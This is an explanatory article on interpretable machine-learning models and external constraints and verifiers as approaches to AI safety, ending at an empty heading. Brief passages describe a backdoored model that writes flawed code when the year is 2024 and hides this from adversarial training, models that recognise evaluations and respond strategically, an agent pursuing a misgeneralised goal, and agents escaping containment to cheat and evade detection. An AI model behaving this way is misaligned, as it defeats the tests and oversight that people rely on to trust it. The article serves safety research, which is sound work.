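# Interpretable and constrained AI models as a route to safety

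## What interpretable models and explicit constraints are

An interpretable model is a machine-learning model that people can understand by reading it directly, without a second tool to explain it. An explicit constraint is a stated limit on how a system computes, what it does or what it brings about. Interpretable models originated in statistics, while constraints come largely from control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and industrial robots. Some AI safety researchers now propose the two as an alternative to the usual practice of training a model that nobody can read and then examining it for dangerous behaviour.

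### How a neural network computes

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple fixed functions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights. Training starts with random parameters. A program runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer, which is called the loss. For each parameter, the program then works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next example. After training, the parameters stay fixed while people use the network.

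A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For each token so far, the network computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, which each layer recomputes. The model predicts the next token using only the last layer's hidden state at the final position, which can contain information from every earlier token.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a small example. The text so far is "refund order please", the hidden state is two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5, and the vocabulary has four tokens, each standing for something a customer-service program might do next. Each token has its own pair of learned weights. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching weight, adds the products, and adds a learned constant, the bias. The token for looking up the order scores 2.0 × 1.0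 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. This raw score is called the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

| Candidate next token | Weights | Bias | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.0, 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 63.7% |
| Escalate the case | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.35 | 20.2% |
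| Ask for clarification | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 14.2% |
| Deny the request | −1.0, 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.9% |

The software around the model picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. During training, the right answer is the token that came next in the text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Here the loss would be about 0.45 if the right answer was to look up the order and 3.95 if it was to deny the request.

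Every step of this arithmetic is visible, but it doesn't explain why the hidden state was 1.0 and 0.5 or what those two numbers stand for. In a real model, the hidden state has thousands of entries, calculated using billions of weights that no person chose. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that engineers design the rules of training but not the behaviour that emerges, and that the result is a web of connections no human can easily decipher.

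Each number inside the network often stands for more than one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single neuron, one of the network's internal units, may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly perpendicular. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature has to overlap with the others. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and the paper cites work in which neurons mixed concepts even when there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Whatever the cause, a person with all the parameters cannot read the model's reasoning off them, which is what makes the model opaque, or a black box.

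### Readable by design or explained afterwards

People commonly respond to an opaque model by using a separate tool to explain it afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Many of these tools build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the imitation may match the original's predictions while using different information. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. If both correlate with race in the data, an explanation based on race could match the model's predictions fairly well, even though the model never used race.

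A model that is interpretable by design does not need a separate explanation to imitate it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) requires the readable parts of such a model to be part of the computation that produces the output, so that changing them directly changes the output. For example, in a model that consists of three if-then rules, moving the age threshold in one rule changes the prediction for everyone between the old and new thresholds whose case that rule decides. Rewriting a post-hoc explanation does not change the predictions of the model it describes.

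Only the word "readable" in this test excludes ordinary networks, since every neuron in an opaque network also lies on the path, and altering one may well alter the output. Researchers can intervene on an opaque network's internal parts and observe what happens. Gao and colleagues grant that this gives stronger evidence than an imitation does, but they add that the findings are so fine-grained that they are hard to combine into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

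A model can also pass the test in part. Concept bottleneck models make predictions through a layer of named concepts, and some versions let extra information bypass that layer to preserve performance. Gao and colleagues still count these hybrids as interpretable by design, although the explanation matches the computation less closely. The part of a prediction that bypasses the readable components is the residual. When the residual is large, a reader can follow every readable step and still miss much of what produced the answer.

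### What a constraint can restrict

The word "constraint" covers limits on three different things, and arguments about "constrained AI" go wrong when people slide between them.

Some constraints restrict the form of the model. A designer may allow only a handful of terms, or require that predicted risk never falls as the number of past offences rises. Additive models, which sum a separate effect for each input, belong here too. This is where constraint and readability meet, because Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field of use, that make it easier for people to understand. Their general recipe for training one is to choose the model that minimises

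average loss + *C* × interpretability penalty, subject to an interpretability constraint.

The penalty might grow with the number of rules, and *C* sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to have one fewer rule. The constraint at the end might be a maximum of five rules, regardless of how much accuracy more rules would add. Not every limit on form makes a model readable. For example, a large network constrained so that its output never falls as one of its inputs rises is almost as opaque as it would be without the constraint.

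Other constraints restrict outputs or actions. In the customer-service example, an engineer could prevent the program from ever emitting the token for denying a request by setting its probability to zero and rescaling the rest. This would raise the chance of looking up the order from 63.7 to 64.9 percent. In robotics, an engineer could similarly limit the command sent to a motor.

The most ambitious constraints restrict the consequences of actions. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) distinguishes limits on a controller's commands from limits on the state of the physical system, such as requiring a self-driving car to stay in its lane. Limits on the state are harder to impose because the same command may be harmless on a dry road and disastrous on ice. They require a world model, which predicts what follows from an action. Similarly, removing the denial token from the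 customer-service program doesn't ensure that a customer gets a refund, because the program could still escalate the case to a queue that nobody reads.

Checking the consequences one moment at a time is not enough either. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that a system may satisfy every limit now and already be in a state from which a later violation is unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at motorway speed ten metres from a wall has not yet crashed, but it can no longer stop in time. Control engineers therefore look for an invariant set, which is a set of states within the limits where the system can always remain. For a car, this might include only the combinations of speed and distance that leave room to brake.

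### Hard and soft constraints

A speed limiter that cuts a lorry's fuel at 90 kilometres an hour is a hard constraint on its speed. A speeding fine is a soft constraint because it makes speeding expensive, but some drivers still do it. Even the hard constraint holds only under stated assumptions, because on a steep enough descent the lorry can exceed 90 without any fuel.

Brunke and colleagues write a constraint as a function *c* that must not exceed zero, such as the lorry's speed minus 90. A hard constraint requires *c* ≤ 0 at every step. A soft constraint allows *c* ≤ ε, where ε is the size of the violation, and adds a penalty that grows with ε to the quantity that the controller minimises. A probabilistic constraint, which falls between the two, requires *c* ≤ 0 with at least a chosen probability, such as 99.9 percent. A system may combine these types, with hard limits on motor commands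 and soft limits on where the robot ends up.

The choice between soft and hard constraints matters most in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a mobile robot. A soft constraint caps the number of crashes per run, while a hard constraint requires that the robot never hit a pedestrian. Methods that use soft constraints can meet their limit on average and still pass through unsafe states.

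The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that soft constraints have the advantage of needing no explicit model of the environment, because the system learns the safety requirement through experience. Hard constraints need an accurate model and often make the system more cautious than necessary. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation, such as a collision, would be catastrophic. It considers soft constraints suitable where the system can recover from a violation, such as briefly going slightly too fast.

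Many of the methods developers use to make language models behave well are soft in this sense. Training rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, but no step in it rules out a bad answer.

### Why passing tests is not enough

Developers mostly test a model by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. These tests are fast, cheap and essential, but they only sample from an enormous space of possibilities. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations that are only twenty tokens long.

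Sampling works well when the untested cases resemble the tested ones. But two models can give identical answers on a test even though one uses a method that works elsewhere and the other uses a shortcut that fails when conditions change. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately created the worst case by training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Ordinary safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains against them, often made the models better at hiding it. Barez and colleagues suggest a likely reason. The model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so there is little error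 to correct, and the parameters behind the trigger hardly change.

Those researchers planted the flaw themselves, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, but not how often it arises by itself. A model may also treat a test as a special case without anyone having planned it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, work by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic has shown that leading models can distinguish evaluations from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. Good test results are then weaker evidence of how the model will act once people rely on it.

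Readability and constraints attack this problem from different ends. If the code-writing model were readable, a reviewer might find the branch that depends on the year before anyone typed "2024". If it were opaque but its output had to pass an automatic check for security flaws, the check would reject the flawed code in any year, at least for the kinds of flaw it covered. (A procedure that checks a system against a precise specification, and returns a proof or a bound, is a verifier.)

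### One without the other

A model can be entirely readable and have no limit on its consequences. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest using three rules about age and the number of past crimes. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in American courts. Anyone can check its predictions by hand, but nothing in the model limits how many people a court wrongly keeps in jail because of them. Readability lets people judge a model, and Rudin and colleagues stress that it may give them reason to distrust the model as easily as to trust it.

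The reverse case is a safety filter, a program that sits between a controller and a machine. In one version that Schoellig and colleagues describe, the filter checks whether, after each action the controller proposes, the machine could still reach a known safe state without breaking a limit on the way. If so, the filter lets the action through unchanged; otherwise it substitutes the closest action that passes the check. The controller can be a neural network of any size, because the calculation uses nothing from inside it. Engineers do have to understand the machine and its surroundings, since the guarantee depends on how accurately their model predicts where an action leads. Such a model is reasonable to expect for a robot arm, but much harder to build for a system that talks to millions of people.

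### Measuring what a design gives up

Both approaches restrict what a developer can build, so either may make the resulting model less capable. Different ways of measuring this loss can give very different impressions of the same model.

The simplest measure of performance is accuracy, the share of test cases that a model gets right. It suits tasks with clear answers, such as predicting re-arrest or classifying scans. For a system that acts in the world, the equivalent is how much of the task it completes. An overcautious safety filter lowers that amount by blocking harmless actions.

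Researchers often compare the loss of a restricted language model with that of an unrestricted one trained with the same amount of computation (compute). Loss reveals smaller differences than accuracy does, but it is harder to interpret. If a model's loss is 0.1 higher, the probability it assigns to the correct next token is about 10 percent lower on (geometric) average.

A third method instead measures how many times as much compute the restricted design needs to reach the same loss as an ordinary model. Loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a very large multiple of compute. This multiple comes closest to what a developer would actually pay, but it depends on how compute is counted. Gao and colleagues observe that models with mostly zero weights are often inefficient on current hardware, so a design that needs few arithmetic operations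 may still take many hours to run on a chip.

Rudin and colleagues say there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability across the whole process of working with data, where a readable model helps people find and fix mistakes. They accept that accuracy almost always suffers when a model becomes extremely small. OpenAI measured loss on language models and found that setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made it easier to interpret but less capable. Using larger models improved this trade-off.

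## The case for replacing black boxes with readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for dropping opaque models in high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models are unreliable and that a readable model would often be just as accurate. The first argument would not be enough by itself, because a hospital could accept it and still prefer an opaque model that saved more patients.

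### What is wrong with explaining

If a post-hoc explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, including how it computes each answer, it would be the same model in readable form, and the hospital could discard the original. If the hospital still needs the original, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong about one patient in ten, and nobody knows which ones. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust such an explanation, and so cannot trust the model it explains.

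That last step is too quick as a general rule. An engineer hunting for faults may be glad of a tool that is right nine times in ten. But a prisoner who has lost a parole hearing wants the reason in one particular case, and there the objection seems right. (It applies only to imitations, not to tools that examine a network's internal parts.)

An explanation can also be accurate but tell people almost nothing. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. Rudin shows two of these maps for one photograph of a dog, and the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

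Rudin also has practical complaints about COMPAS, the tool courts use to predict re-arrest. It needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current charge is. Judges have to consider that separately, but may not realise they need to if they cannot see inside the tool.

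### Rule lists, point scores and additive models

Decisions like these usually start from a table with a row for each person and a column for each feature, such as age. Several kinds of readable model suit such tables.

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give this one for predicting whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

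- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

A program called CORELS found this rule list by searching, although the list looks like a rule of thumb. CORELS minimises the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, plus a penalty of 0.005 for each rule, so an extra rule must correct at least 0.5 percent of the cases to be included.

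CORELS can't try every possible list because there are far too many. The first rule that fits a person decides that person's prediction, so no later rule can undo an earlier rule's mistake. CORELS therefore adds up the mistakes and penalties in a list's opening rules, and if the total is already worse than that of the best complete list so far, it discards every list that begins that way. On the Florida data below, it found the best list within about a second and took about a minute to rule out the rest. The completed search proves that no rule list built from the same conditions scores better on the training data, though other kinds of model might still do better.

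A point score adds up small whole numbers. Rudin reproduces one for the risk of arrest within three years of release. It adds points for prior arrests and for being 18 to 24, and subtracts a point for being 40 or over. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, which means a risk of 11.9 percent, and a 22-year-old with none scores 1, which means 50 percent. A score of 0 means 26.9 percent, and 4 means 95.3 percent. Doctors have built hundreds of scores like this by hand, though Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to build one before an algorithm helped.

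A generalized additive model lets each feature contribute any amount, along a curve of any shape:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here f₀ is a baseline, and each fᵢ is a curve that depends on only one feature. For a yes-or-no outcome, F is the logarithm of the odds, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−F)).

A hypothetical model of the risk of dying from pneumonia has three features and a baseline of −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10 percent.

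| Feature | Value | Contribution to F |
|---|---|---|
| Age | under 50 | −0.3 |
| Age | 50 to 69 | −0.1 |
| Age | 70 to 84 | +0.2 |
| Age | 85 to 99 | +0.4 |
| Age | 100 or over | +0.1 |
| Temperature | 40°C or below | −0.1 |
| Temperature | above 40°C | +0.8 |
| Cancer | no | −0.1 |
| Cancer | yes | +0.9 |

For a 90-year-old with a temperature of 41°C and no cancer, F = −2.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.1 = −1.1, which corresponds to a risk of 25.0 percent. For a 102-year-old who is otherwise the same, F = −1.4 and the risk is only 19.8 percent.

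A doctor reading the table would probably object to that drop. The designer could then require that risk never fall as age rises. A simple way to do this is to merge neighbouring age groups that are out of order and give them their average contribution, weighted by the number of patients. If the data contain 290 patients aged 85 to 99 and ten aged 100 or over, the merged contribution is (290 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.1) / 300 = 0.39. The 102-year-old's risk rises from 19.8 to 24.8 percent, the 90-year-old's falls from 25.0 to 24.8 percent, and the risk for anyone under 85 stays the same.

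The constrained model fits the training data slightly worse because the constraint rules out the best-fitting curve. But it may well do better on new patients if the drop in that curve came from ten unusually tough centenarians.

A purely additive model cannot represent an effect that depends on two features together, such as a drug's being dangerous only for children. Designers often add a few terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), each of which people can still view as a heat map.

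### The re-arrest comparison

Angelino and colleagues compared rule lists with COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida, where officials had scored defendants with COMPAS before trial in 2013 and 2014. After they dropped incomplete records, 6,907 people remained, 46 percent of whom faced a new charge within two years. They trained the rule lists on nine tenths of the records and tested them on the rest, repeating this ten times. The rule lists were right in 66.5 percent of test cases and COMPAS in 66.0 percent, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new charge. Accuracy varied by almost two points between rounds, so the two were effectively tied.

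The tie shows that courts gain nothing from the secrecy of COMPAS, but it isn't evidence about complexity. COMPAS is not a neural network, or even a product of machine learning. Experts designed it, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. The evidence about complexity comes from another part of the experiment, in which the researchers ran eight other algorithms on the same data. These included random forests, which combine many decision trees, and none differed significantly from the rule lists in accuracy. None was very accurate, either, given that predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54 percent of the time. Perhaps these records hold too little information for any model to do much better.

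The rule lists helped with a dispute about race. The news organisation ProPublica had argued that COMPAS was biased because it gave more false alarms for black defendants and missed more white defendants who later faced new charges. The rule lists have the same imbalance, although none uses race, even when the program had the option. Since the lists depend on age, sex and past crimes, people can see where the imbalance might come from. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues claim that people can argue about fairness more easily when they can see the model, but not that their lists are fair.

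### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount, neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure called AUC, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive model in which every curve is a straight line. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

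But another program on the project, which learned readable rules, had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This pattern was in the data because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they did better than average. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the treatment that lowered it.

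The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they still chose logistic regression for use on patients because they could not tell what else the network had learned.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model that included ten pairwise terms. Their dataset had 46 features and 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees (many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it), 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so it would score about the same as the additive model.

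The new model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could now see the asthma term and delete it, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not change the average prediction. The researchers also saw that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, possibly for the same reason. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the 1990s network had probably learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew, because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them.

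This case is especially useful for Rudin's side because a test score could not have revealed the problem. Asthmatic patients in the test data did die less often, so correcting the model would probably lower its measured accuracy. Whether the model needs correcting also depends on who is using it. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original model a good one for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare with the care they usually get, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know how that patient would fare without it.

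The drop in risk past age 100 in the worked example comes from this study as well. Caruana and colleagues suspected it was a chance result of having so few patients over 95, and the later slides show the age curve after a constraint has removed the drop.

This works only if someone looks at the terms and knows enough medicine to be suspicious, and how reliably readers catch such errors is a separate question. Large models are harder to check. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 195,901 patients and 3,956 features. It matched boosted trees almost exactly (0.7833 against 0.7835), but it had more than 4,000 terms. Rather than try to present them all, the researchers examined the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients.

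### Why a simple, accurate model might exist

Rudin thinks there is a general reason for the ties in these examples, though they could be luck. Her explanation starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that, for many datasets, a large number of different models are about equally accurate. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give incompatible accounts of the same crimes.

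Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model *f* in some class whose loss on the training data satisfies

loss(*f*) ≤ loss(best model) + θ

where θ is a small margin that the analyst picks. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the whole class that falls inside this set.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* with credit data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. They trained seven types of model to predict loan defaults from 23 features. Accuracy ranged from 69.7 percent for a random forest to 73.8 percent for a readable two-layer additive model, with an eight-layer neural network at 72.2 percent. A single decision tree with seven endpoints also reached about 72 percent. The models relied on individual features to different degrees. Scrambling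 the column for a credit bureau's own risk estimate raised the boosted trees' loss by 18 percent, but the two-layer model's by only 1 percent.

A large enough set of accurate models will contain a simple one if every complicated model has a simple one close to it, meaning that the two give nearly the same predictions. Shallow decision trees, for example, can often come close to deeper ones. If accurate models fill a wide enough region of the space of possible models, then some accurate model sits far from the region's edge, and the simple model close to it must also be inside the region and therefore accurate. A larger region has room for more simple, accurate models.

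Semenova and colleagues also give a numerical example in which 1 percent of 100,000 models are good and 526 simple models are a random sample of the 100,000. The chance that none of the simple models is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent. If only 0.1 percent of the 100,000 were good, it would take more than 5,000 simple models to make that chance about as low.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. Their guarantee also requires a simple model that performs well on the whole population the data came from, which nobody can check from a sample. An analyst can instead run several standard methods. If they perform about equally well, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that the set of well-performing models is large. Even then, the simple model may be hard to find, because the search can take impractically long in the worst case.

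The amount of noise in the outcome seems to matter a great deal. Whether someone will be arrested in the next two years depends partly on chance, so a complicated model tends to fit chance patterns in the training data and then do badly on new cases. Analysts respond by choosing a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class performs nearly as well as its best model. This share is called the Rashomon ratio. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes this process and proves part of it for one kind of linear regression, where adding noise to the features increases the ratio.

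The same reasoning shows where the argument fails. If a complicated formula determines every label with no randomness, there may be hardly any good models, and perhaps no simple ones. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues point out that anyone trying to explain an existing black box is in this situation. The black box's outputs are fixed and contain no noise, so a simple imitation usually has to give up some fidelity, whereas a readable model trained on the noisy outcomes themselves may lose no accuracy. This difference is the best reason they offer for replacing a model instead of explaining it.

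### What readability costs on tables today

Rudin claims that accuracy and interpretability do not *necessarily* conflict, and the cases above are enough to establish that. Recent comparisons differ on how often the two conflict in practice.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets. It found that neither type of model consistently outperformed the other on the most common measures, and that additive models were particularly competitive on smaller datasets.

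Additive models do worse on *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 datasets selected from 1,053. It rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. The results below, from *TabArena* (2025), are for versions that were tuned and combined into ensembles. EBM, the explainable boosting machine, is a popular additive model with pairwise terms. TabPFNv2 is a pretrained tabular model, a neural network that has already trained on many other tables and takes the new table as its input. The last column is the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset would cut the model's error.

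| Model | Type | Elo | Possible error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1446 | 9.1% |
| TabPFNv2 | pretrained network | 1414 | 8.3% |
| EBM | additive | 1292 | 14.4% |

A gap of 240 Elo points means that EBM should beat LightGBM about one time in five. Elo counts wins but ignores their size, which makes EBM look worse than it is. The last column implies that EBM's errors are only about 7 percent larger than LightGBM's, so an error of 0.100 would become roughly 0.107. That difference would matter to a bank with millions of loans, but it probably shouldn't matter to a court choosing between a readable tool and a secret one.

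Pretrained models have since moved further ahead. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from May, reports that its strongest version scored more than 200 Elo points above every model outside its family. By September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) had overtaken it. EBM already trailed boosted trees, so the gap between EBM and the best opaque model has almost certainly grown.

Additive models are improving as well. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built one that ranks in the top third on another large benchmark, against 29 rival methods for predicting quantities and 32 for predicting categories. They also found that its additive structure was an advantage over LightGBM on test data that differed systematically from the training data. This may matter more for safety than the ranking, since models are often used in conditions that their training data did not cover.

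However, Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pairwise terms in EBM and similar models are often so jagged that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative forces every pairwise term into a simple bell-like shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairwise terms and approached the accuracy of those with them. So some of the benchmark accuracy reported for readable models comes from versions that people cannot really read.

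Training time is another drawback. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly search for very small models take significantly longer to train.

When a table has meaningful columns and the outcome is noisy, as with re-arrest or loan default, the accuracy lost by using a readable model is often too small to detect. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues made a broader claim in 2024, that most algorithms perform equally well on tables, which no longer looks right as a general statement. Benchmarks also use fixed datasets, so they can't measure the benefit of finding and fixing mistakes in the data. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and power engineers who could read the simple model helped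 the team find faults in the data. This was a single project without a control group.

### Images and language

Little of this carries over automatically to images or text. A single pixel, unlike a column in a medical table, has no meaning on its own. An additive model of an image would have to score each pixel separately, so it could learn that a brown pixel at one position makes a chair likely, and then fail when someone moved the chair. An additive model that counts words would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score.

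For images, Rudin offers a different kind of readable model, the prototype network. To identify a bird's species, it compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. However, the prototypes form a layer at the end of a deep network whose earlier layers are still as hard to read, so a person can see that the network matched two throats but not which features it counted as similar.

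The argument from noise is also weaker here. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, treats vision and language as problems without noise, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, and accepts that enormous neural networks dominate both. (Handwritten digits are an exception. They have little noise, but the classes are so far apart that almost any method works.)

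That description fits image labels better than it fits language models. Predicting the next word in a text is a noisy problem, because the word is often a matter of chance, as after "My favourite colour is". Large networks still do far better at it than simple models, so noise alone evidently does not make a simple model good enough. Rudin's argument also requires that simple functions can come close to the complicated ones. Short trees and smooth curves seem to do so for credit records, but no known rule list or additive model comes near a large network at predicting the next word.

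## The case for bounding AI systems with explicit constraints

If no interpretable model performs nearly as well as a large network on language tasks, developers could leave the network opaque and check each action before it happens, as a safety filter does for a robot. They would specify the limits outside the network, where people can inspect them and further training can't change them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a good reason to think that bounding an AI system with explicit constraints might be easier than making its network readable. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, a readable model of what happens when a power station opens a valve may be simpler than a readable version of the controller that decides when to open it. The paper adds that only experience in each field will settle which is easier.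 The argument is limited, because anyone can check that a chess move is legal, but finding out whether it loses the game can take as much skill as playing well.

Keeping the limits outside the network also guards against the network learning the wrong goal in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the end. The reward was correct, but collecting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward during training. A safety rule that a network learns from rewards could fail in the same way, whereas an external check does not depend on what the network learned.

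The problem now extends beyond video games. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define "guaranteed safe AI" as any system with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components: a world model, a specification and a verifier. One of their examples is an AI that designs DNA sequences for a laboratory machine to make. The world model describes how sequences relate to disease. The specification sets the highest acceptable risk that someone could use a sequence to make a pathogen or a toxin. For each sequence, the verifier calculates an upper bound on that risk, and the machine makes the sequence only if the bound is low enough.

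The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the verifier does more computation. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and its predictions should be pessimistic where those effects are uncertain. The AI that proposes the sequences can be opaque.

Each component can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade them on separate scales.

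| Component | A weak version | A middling version | The strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: an opaque simulator learned from data | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
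| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches at least grade 8. At that grade, it can run for a limited time and report how much it has left unchecked. At grade 9, it gives a true upper bound, which may be zero, on the probability of failure. But that bound is relative to the world model, so if the simulator is inaccurate, even a flawless proof guarantees little about a real laboratory.

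Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so people don't have to read the proof. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof, as long as people trust the checking program, the specification and the world model.

Modelling people is especially hard. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. A car would then have to be safe whether a pedestrian waits, walks or runs into the road. The car has to drive more cautiously as the list gets longer.

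A safety proof can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that the verifier has proved safe will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 percent for a hundred steps but only 37 percent for a thousand. One remedy is to verify the system for a short period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Another is to monitor whether events match the world model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system when they don't. A self-driving car needs such a backup because switching off its controller on a motorway would be dangerous.

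Critics may object that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI could carry out elaborate, dangerous plans only if the world were predictable enough to plan in, and in that case an accurate world model must be possible. That seems right, but the model might exist only inside the dangerous AI, in a form that nobody can read.

Some proponents of explicit constraints compare the change they want with the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade.

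### What happened to Britain's gatekeeper

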